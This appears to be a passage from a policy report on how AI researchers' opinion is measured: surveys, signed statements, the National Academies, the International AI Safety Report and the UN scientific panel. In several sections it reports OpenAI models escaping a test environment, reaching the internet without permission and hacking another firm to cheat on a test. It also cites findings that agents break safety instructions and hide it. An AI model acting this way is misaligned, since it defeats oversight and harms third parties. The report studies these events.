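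The confusion could matter for AI policy because the document discusses limits on who can use or distribute the most advanced models, and export controls on the chips that run them. Its authors thought such measures might gain some time but probably wouldn't last as the technology spread around the world. A lobbyist opposing one of these controls could tell a senator that the National Academies consider it ineffective in the long run. The senator would learn only from the small print that this was the judgement of three authors and that the document officially contains no conclusions.

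The format is still useful for narrow technical questions, which three people can answer in months. Readers can also look up who those people are, which is harder with the anonymous chapters of a consensus study. The format would work badly for a question like Coxon's, on which experts differ widely, because the answer would depend heavily on which three people the Academies chose.

### The missing study

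No consensus study by the National Academies appears to have examined whether people could lose control of advanced AI, whether models might secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or whether companies should stop training larger models. The study of AI and work mentions safety as one of several concerns that could slow AI's spread. The life sciences study is about people misusing AI. The committee on safety-critical systems put the wider subject of "AI safety" outside its scope, but said those concerns might still deserve urgent attention.

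That committee chose an odd scope. It considered only physical harm to people or property, which would certainly include an AI system that killed people. But its description of the wider AI safety debate lists privacy, fairness, inequality and other social harms, and leaves out loss of control. It also chose to focus on physical machines rather than chatbots, although its statement of task emphasized "very large or complex models". Most of the worry about losing control concerns the kind of model that runs a chatbot.

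The cybersecurity paper, which came closest to the subject, was meant to consider AI as a tool for attackers, as a tool for defenders and as a target. On July 21, less than four weeks after it was published, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into another company's systems. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test and calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. The incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the paper's three categories, because no human attacker had used the models as a tool.

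Kearney published the Academies' account of their AI safety work two months later, and it includes no study of such incidents. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* page has a longer list of news, with more than 30 items from 2022 onwards on subjects from weather forecasting to cancer care, but it doesn't include one either. The closest title is *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, from April 2022, but the Academies filed it under "Perspectives", and it isn't a consensus study.

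The risk of losing control of AI is concrete enough for experts to write about together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out the same month as OpenAI's disclosure, has a section on assessing that risk. An Academies committee could also begin by asking which research is needed most.

Newer projects mostly continue the established pattern. The National Academies plan an international workshop and consensus study on biological threats designed with AI. Their *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, still being formed, will look at research integrity and peer review. The medical academy began a two-year project on AI and patient safety in spring 2026. In October, the National Academies' *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026) workshop included a discussion of whether AI agents could realistically run the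 power grid on their own. Each of these concerns a use of AI that some agency or profession already oversees. Losing control of a general-purpose model isn't clearly any one agency's responsibility, which may be part of why no agency has paid for a study of it.

Congress could also get help with AI risk from outside the Academies. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, the lawyer Zoë Baird (2026) called in October for a bipartisan commission with public and private members, modeled on the one that followed the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could openly recommend laws, which two of the three Academies committees could not. It would also be openly political, and agreement among its members would be even weaker evidence of what AI researchers think than agreement on an Academies committee.

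The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts* could start the missing study of loss of control, though someone would have to fund it. The committee chooses its own topics and can propose consensus studies or rapid consultations. If the study began in December 2026, it would appear in April 2028 if it took as long as the one on the life sciences, or in late 2030 if it took as long as the one on AI and work. Kokotajlo gave AI companies a 50 percent chance of automating their own research by December 2028.

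## How the opinion of AI researchers is measured

The Academies' committee on AI and work reported that experts disagree about the timing of further advances, but it did not say how many hold each view. Several groups have tried to measure this with surveys, which are the best check on any body that claims to report what AI researchers think. Even the careful surveys leave a lot of doubt, mostly because so few researchers reply.

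### Two large surveys

The survey that people quote most is the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). It asked researchers who had published at six leading venues for AI research how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The survey team wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and offered payment. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent by their count.

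According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who got the plainest version of that question gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority.

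O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, distrust questions like these because they think such questions hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their team at University College London (UCL) drew 99,516 author names at random from AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The survey was open for a month in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand.

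The finding that only 3 percent of researchers worry most about existential risk comes from answers that the team sorted into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent, and the largest category, malicious use, for 10.6 percent. But the team put some closely related worries in other categories: alignment and control (4 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). An answer could go into as many as three categories, so these may overlap. If they don't, these three and existential risk add up to 10.4 percent, almost the same as malicious use. Responsible AI UK warned that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story".

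The UCL respondents were also optimistic, and 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. A researcher can think the benefits at least match the risks and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster, if she expects AI to go very well otherwise.

### Regulation, speed and general intelligence

Other surveys asked more directly about policy. In 2022, 41 percent of the language-processing researchers in one survey thought AI should be regulated, and 36 percent agreed that it could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, according to Improve the News' *Survey*. The headline's word for this was "fear," which is a stronger claim than thinking a catastrophe plausible.

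By 2025, support for regulation seemed to have grown. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation. The two surveys reached different kinds of people, so they can't establish a trend, but the release of ChatGPT between them may well have changed some minds.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. These results are compatible, since someone can expect AGI to arrive in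 another way.

Severin Field's survey, published in 2025, is much smaller. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about a tenth replied. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and it is central to most arguments about losing control of AI. Surveys about extinction may therefore count the opinions of many people who don't know one of the main arguments for expecting it.

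| Survey | People asked | When | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL | 99,516 authors of AI papers on arXiv | June and July 2024 | 4,260 analysed | 4% to 8% |
| Field | 1,090, mostly NeurIPS authors | Published 2025 | About 110 | 10% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The rate falls to 5.3 percent if we count only the 5,318 who finished, and to 4.3 percent if we count only the 4,260 whose answers the team used.

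*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half the AI researchers in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the UCL survey two years earlier, four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent said it should, according to Tech Brew (2025).

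That looks like a real shift. Somebody who is happy with the current pace could still object to "as quickly as possible", so the UCL question should have been easier for cautious researchers to agree with. But the comparison works only if the two surveys reached similar people. A legislator who sees "more than half" in a news story should find out who was asked, how many replied and what their options were. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the four answers Field offered on when to build AGI: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. A researcher who picked either of the middle two could answer yes or no when asked whether to slow down.

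### Who counts as an AI researcher

AI Impacts counted people as AI researchers if they had published at a leading venue. UCL used a looser definition that included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. A quarter of UCL's respondents did not say that their job "mostly" involved AI. Both definitions exclude people at AI companies who don't publish, and 77 percent of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

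Another option is to survey people who study AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer, see how the group answered, and then answer again. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 46 percent listed AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes as an area of expertise. Only 9 worked for a company developing the most advanced models.

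These experts have probably thought harder about the question than a typical NeurIPS author. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so a poll of specialists will tend to overstate how worried the wider field is. Polling all authors instead gives a lot of weight to people who have hardly considered the matter. A body reporting opinion could give both figures and label each with the group polled.

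Self-selected samples can be much further off. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question beforehand. The median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to who attended, though the altered wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

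### The researchers who don't reply

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 AI researchers. Only 150 reply, and 90 of those, or 60 percent, agree with some statement. The surveyors don't know what the other 850 think. If none of them agrees, the true share is 90 out of 1,000, or 9 percent. If all of them agree, it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94 percent. Inviting 100,000 people wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. The surveyors can conclude that about 60 percent of researchers agree only if they assume that the people who didn't reply are similar to those who did.

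Neither extreme is believable, so it's more useful to ask how different the two groups would have to be for the result to change. If 60 percent of respondents agree with a statement, the odds of agreement among them are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If people who agree are *r* times as likely to reply as people who don't, the odds among all researchers are 1.5/*r*. The majority disappears at *r* = 1.5, for example if 18 percent of those who agree reply and 12 percent of those who disagree do. At *r* = 3, only a third of researchers agree.

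Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation about the AI Impacts survey in a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. About 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something as bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as other researchers, the true share would be much lower, but still only a little under 20 percent.

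Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the bias is much smaller than that. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median was also 5 percent.

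This makes it hard to argue that worried researchers produced the 5 percent by answering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts let people who declined explain why. Twelve did, and two said they wanted to prevent the results they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show how common that motive is.

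Another commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested asking a smaller random sample and paying each person more. If 80 percent of a sample replied and 60 percent of them agreed, the share of the whole sample who agreed would be between 48 and 68 percent, whatever the people who didn't reply thought. With 1,000 people, chance variation would add a few points either way. AI Impacts describes paying 2,000 people $50 each, a total of $100,000, which would pay 800 people $125 each. It isn't clear that $125 would persuade a well-paid engineer at an AI company, and a conference such as NeurIPS might do better by asking people when they register.

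### Wording

Grace and her colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of some questions, and the answers were inconsistent. One version asked for the chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the chance of the same outcome from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second chance can't be larger than the first, because every case that counts under the narrower question also counts under the broader one. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the two medians can't both be good measures of what the group believes.

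The effect on timelines was much larger. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Asked when every occupation could be fully automated, they gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks. A legislator who heard only one of them might plan very differently from one who heard only the other.

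The format of an answer can also affect the estimate. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Applied to the researchers' median, that would turn 5 percent into roughly 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that the effect has been found only once, and that somebody who means one in a million and wants a round number would put 0 or 1 percent, which seems right. A reply of 5 percent probably means that the respondent takes the risk seriously, but probably not that he has a reason to prefer 5 percent to 2 or 10.

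Grace thinks many respondents may have pictured something other than literal extinction, since several mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Newspapers have often reported that researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

### Answers that go out of date

In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. Part of the change may have come about because the survey invited authors from six venues instead of two, but a forecast that moves 13 years in one year is not much use three years later.

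Surveyors also take a long time to publish. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, about 20 months after their respondents answered and well over a year after OpenAI released o1-preview. In October 2025, AI Impacts still listed its 2024 results as "coming soon".

A survey of mathematicians shows how quickly opinion data can go out of date. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all the respondents answered before October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. The survey came out later that month, which is extremely fast, but it still mostly recorded opinion from before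 the event readers most wanted to ask about. The respondents may have become gloomier since, but only a new survey could show by how much.

Old survey results stay in use because there is nothing to replace them. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers surveyed in 2023. Asking models is quick and cheap, but Kauk warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. A legislator who asked a chatbot what AI researchers think could easily get a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey results.

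### Signatures

Researchers can express a shared opinion quickly by signing a public statement. The best known, from 2023, begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement's "hundreds of luminaries" to support a claim that the field broadly agrees about the danger. The signatures show that concern isn't confined to a few eccentrics. But nobody knows how many researchers saw the statement and chose not to sign, and signers could have put the risk anywhere from a tenth of a percent to near certainty.

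In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but so did thousands of people with no connection to AI research, so the number of signatures is a very poor measure of researchers' opinion. One of the call's conditions for lifting the ban is a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely. A government that adopted this condition would need someone to decide when the consensus existed, and the call doesn't specify who that would be or how they would decide.

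*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is better evidence because everyone who signed it works for a company developing the most advanced AI, and the academic surveys mostly miss such people. The 1,171 signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They see "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace it.

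The statement doesn't give the number of people who could have signed. If the companies had 10,000 eligible employees, about 12 percent signed, and if they had 30,000, about 4 percent did. As with the Academy members' letter of March 2025, nobody knows what the people who didn't sign thought. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on July 28, when 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous.

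It's also easy to read too much into the statement they signed. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that it showed "strong consensus". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told the magazine that "they don't want a pause". Wanting the ability to slow down is different from wanting to slow down now, and a reader who combined the signed statement with the survey that Sandle reported could easily miss the difference.

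Some statements claim a consensus outright. In *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, more than 200 people with academic posts or doctorates affirm that AI can worsen discrimination and that governments need to act. Plenty of research shows that AI can worsen discrimination, and the letter cites some of it, but the 200 signatures add little to that evidence. The call for government action is a recommendation, and the phrase "scientific consensus" makes it look like another research finding.

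### Panels that vote by name

Economists have a method that avoids several of these problems. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school keeps a panel of several dozen prominent economists and regularly sends them statements about policy. Each member says how strongly she agrees or disagrees, or that she is uncertain, and rates her confidence from 1 to 10, with the option to add a comment. The center publishes every answer under the member's name, along with the totals, unweighted and weighted by confidence.

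Weighting votes by confidence can reverse the result. Suppose ten AI researchers vote on whether current safety tests can detect a model that hides its abilities. Six say yes with a confidence of 3, and four say no with a confidence of 9. The unweighted vote is 6 to 4 in favour, but the weighted vote is 18 to 36 against. Neither total is the correct one, since the four could be experts on hidden abilities or just very sure of themselves. But readers can look up who they are and what else they said, which they can't do with an anonymous survey or a consensus report.

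The panel's members are known, so anyone can see how many didn't answer. They can also respond within weeks and vote on the same statement again a year later. The main weakness is that the organisers choose the members. The Clark Center draws its American panel from a handful of leading economics departments, so the panel shows the views of eminent economists, which may differ from those of most economists. Judging by the anonymous signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, many company employees on an AI panel might refuse to vote by name on whether their employer's tests work, and those who agreed might vote more cautiously than they would in private.

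The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects predictions from the same experts over time. In 2025 the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent, a gap that a median alone would not show.

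A panel's probabilities can also be scored later. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, came in November 2026, more than 13 years before the panel's deadline. One event doesn't prove that the optimistic quarter understood AI better, and people who gave 30 percent hadn't ruled it out. But after 50 or 100 such questions, a legislator would have some idea whose forecasts to trust, which she couldn't get from a one-off survey or open letter.

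### A ten-second poll

Peter Vickers and his colleagues at Durham want to be able to poll scientists worldwide whenever a question comes up. They got a 34 percent response rate in their COVID-19 pilot by making the survey personal and short. A local coordinator at each institution emailed her own colleagues what the team called a ten-second survey, which asked them to rate one statement on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

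Even with a 34 percent response rate, if 60 percent of those who replied agreed with a statement, the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 86 percent, depending on how everyone else would have answered. That is still much narrower than 9 to 94 percent, and a ten-second survey probably puts off fewer people who dislike the topic than a 15-minute one. Vickers and his colleagues could also repeat it often to keep the results more current.

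The pilot tested the method on an easy question, and polling researchers about AI would be harder for two reasons. First, the network would need coordinators inside AI companies, whose managers might not want their staff polled on whether the products are dangerous. Second, a five-level agreement scale suits statements that science has settled or nearly settled. It would work badly for "AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe", because people with very different estimates of the risk could give the same answer, just as they can agree on a committee's sentence. Statements with a number, such as "the chance is above 5 percent", would work better. Respondents could answer three or four of them in under a minute, and the answers would show most of the spread in their estimates.

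### Reporting a split

As far as these surveys can show, AI researchers mostly agree on some questions. Most want more research on making AI safe, and hardly any think AI will do no good. Two-thirds of UCL's respondents thought people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do, and more than 65 percent wanted some limit on companies' use of public text and images to train models.

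AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon AI will outperform people and how fast companies should go. Many put the chance of catastrophe at a few percent or less, and the rest give a range of much higher numbers, so the answers don't form two opposing camps. Neither "most researchers think AI is safe" nor "most researchers fear extinction" summarizes them well.

A single short text could still report the split fairly. It might read: "In October 2023, 15 percent of about 20,000 AI authors replied to a survey. Half of those who replied put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar at 5 percent or more. On every version of the question, at least 38 percent put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more. Authors who did not reply may think differently."

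A researcher who puts the risk at zero and one who puts it at 50 percent could both sign that, because it reports opinion without committing either to the other's view. The 1956 radiation panel could have published its geneticists' estimates in the same way. A legislator who would support a safety law only if the risk were above 5 percent could see that researchers, at least those who replied, are about evenly divided on whether it is. She should still be wary of the numbers, which are three years old and come from about one author in seven.

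## The international expert panels on AI

A survey can show how AI researchers divide on a question but not which side the evidence supports. Two international groups of experts try to weigh that evidence for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a UN panel whose 40 members took office in February 2026. Both borrow from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but unlike the IPCC, neither lets governments approve its conclusions.

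### One chair and a hundred experts

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver a report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for another international summit.

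The rules give Bengio, the chair, a lot of control. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the procedure for the first report. The chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) could each nominate one member. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes university professors and at least one official, Canada's chief science adviser. The nominees comment on drafts but can't veto any of the text.

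Their comments can still change the text. Ireland objected that early drafts neglected AI's effect on human rights, and the writers dealt with this in later versions, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*.

Because the chair controls the scope, the report can also change direction quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns. A National Academies committee would have needed every sponsor to agree to a change that large.

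The UK government owns the report's copyright and supplies most of the support staff. Of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat, nine work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The writers had full discretion over the content. But the report depends on one government's continued interest, and the UK has promised to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a permanent home.

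### A synthesis that its contributors needn't endorse

The 2025 International AI Safety Report involved 96 experts and the 2026 edition more than 100, but their roles differed widely. In 2026, 33 writers worked under Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists checked early drafts, and 24 senior advisers and the government nominees reviewed a later, full draft. None of the writers listed a developer of leading AI models as an employer, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all took part in the review.

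According to its disclaimer, the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair" or of any particular writer or adviser. This follows from calling the report a synthesis of research. The writers are responsible for describing the studies accurately, which they can do while disagreeing about what will happen. A writer who expects a catastrophe and one who finds the idea silly could both accept that models have deceived people in laboratory tests. The report is therefore an assessment of evidence and can't serve as a record of opinion, even among the hundred people it names.

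The 2024 rules require each report to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Government nominees who still object to a near-final draft can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the rules include no such option for the writers.

Bengio and colleagues describe some disagreements as a set of possible futures. They think AI progress could plausibly slow down by 2030, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This helps a government plan for all three, but it doesn't tell a legislator how likely each one is or how many researchers expect it. The 2026 edition partly addresses this with new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

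Bommasani considers the report the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy, but he is one of its 33 writers. The range of advisers is better evidence of its quality. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of catastrophe for years; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting such warnings; and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought its questions leaned towards doom. If the writers had badly misdescribed the research in either direction, at least one of these three would probably have noticed.

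Shorter updates have followed the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second update, published in November 2025, covered technical and other methods of managing risk.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The reports should be useful for policy without prescribing any, and they can't cover military uses. Within those limits the panel chooses its own subjects, and it can publish a shorter thematic brief whenever it thinks one is needed. It can therefore study an awkward question without anyone commissioning the work, unlike the National Academies.

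Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people did. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the Assembly, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The UN's FAQ about the panel lists the criteria, which include expertise in AI, a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. It doesn't explain how the reviewers weighed these criteria against each other.

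The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said that the Russian member had close ties to Russian state institutions.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and objected to the "non-transparent" selection, AP (2026) reported. The panel isn't allowed even to make recommendations, let alone dictate. But its reports go to a UN forum on AI governance, so a government that wants no UN role there had a reason to oppose the panel too. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, also isn't among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026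 International AI Safety Report, so it has no official part in either body.

Two of the panel's members are US citizens, the data mining researcher Vipin Kumar and the computational linguist Martha Palmer. The limit of two applies to nationality, so members of other nationalities can also work in the United States. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, works at Carnegie Mellon, and Adji Bousso Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Senegal and Latvia, work at Princeton.

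### How many members work on machine learning

Seventeen of the 40 members are machine learning researchers, judging by their main research, as this report did earlier for the National Academy of Sciences. They are Alhanai, Bengio, Dieng, Heidari, Korhonen, Kumar, Ludermir, Marivate, Matsuo, Nakatumba Nabende, Nickel, Palmer, Ravindran, Rokach, Savarese, Schölkopf and Tadesse.

Five others are debatable. Joëlle Barral has a senior research and engineering job at Google DeepMind, Korolova audits algorithms, Qinghua Lu studies how to engineer AI systems safely, Tegawendé Bissyandé works mainly on software, and Mennatallah El-Assady builds visual tools for understanding models. Including them would bring the total to 22. The rest of the panel includes a philosopher, a physicist, a lawyer and a specialist in children's use of the internet.

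Even by the stricter count, the panel has 17 machine learning specialists, more than the ten or so in the National Academy of Sciences' whole computer science section. But the panel covers AI's effects on everything from farming to human rights, and by that count most of its members come from other fields. This is sensible for a body that advises governments on all those effects, but it makes the panel an odd choice to speak for machine learning researchers.

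In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reports that Barral works for Google DeepMind and Tadesse for Microsoft. None of the panel's 40 members works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

At their first meeting, on March 3, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

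### A report in three months

The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, less than four months after that meeting. The members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). They found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

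They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member is expected to endorse in every detail. This is a stronger claim than the one in the International AI Safety Report, whose contributors don't have to agree with it at all. But readers can't tell which points members rejected, or how many of the 40 rejected them.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized that omission in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as agreement, and that the panel had published neither a method for settling disputes nor its members' declarations of interest. The panel's report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the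 criticism didn't come from an opponent of the idea.

The panel had plenty of warning that it needed a procedure for handling disagreement. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed notes of dissenting opinions and two-thirds votes where consensus failed. The resolution included neither, and Oweke says governments left the rules vague because they couldn't agree on them. On the day of the appointments, the British delegate urged the members to settle how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. The panel was new and had a July deadline, which gave it an excuse for putting the report first, but it will have less of an excuse in 2027.

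The deadline came from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others in Geneva on July 6 and 7, where the panel was due to present its findings. Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs summarize the discussion, but governments don't have to respond to the findings or explain why they disregard them.

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked Bengio and Ressa why the panel recommended nothing. Bengio replied that recommendations would make its work "very politicized", according to a United Nations transcript. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. The National Academies also told two of their AI committees not to make recommendations. Those committees still ended up giving advice, without saying who should act on it, and an international panel will probably have the same difficulty. Most readers will take a finding such as "safeguards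 are inadequate" to also be advice to improve them.

### Loss of control, two months later

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment, a subject the National Academies had not addressed. The panel released the brief on September 21, exactly two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

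The members found that basic security practices had been overlooked, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. That should carry some weight with researchers unpersuaded by laboratory demonstrations of deception, though one incident can't establish how often others will happen or how bad they could get.

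The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Releasing it quickly was still very useful, because the National Academies' consensus studies of AI took 15 months or more, and by then a legislator would be asking about a different incident.

A second brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, appeared in the UN Innovation Network's library in November and covers how countries can build the capacity to use AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is scheduled for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

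### What the AI panels took from the climate panel

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the usual model for bodies like these. Governments and accredited organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among the nominees. The authors assess published research in long reports. Government delegates must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

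| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the experts | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and organisations nominate; an elected bureau selects |
| Who sets the question | The chair, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within the Assembly's mandate | Governments approve the outline |
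| Who pays | The UK supplies most of the support staff | Three governments and a foundation so far, with UN staff | Mostly member governments; authors are unpaid |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members | Authors write the report; governments approve the summary |
| How dissent appears | Advisers can ask for a footnote or appendix | No published rule as of July 2026 | Governments can have differing views recorded |
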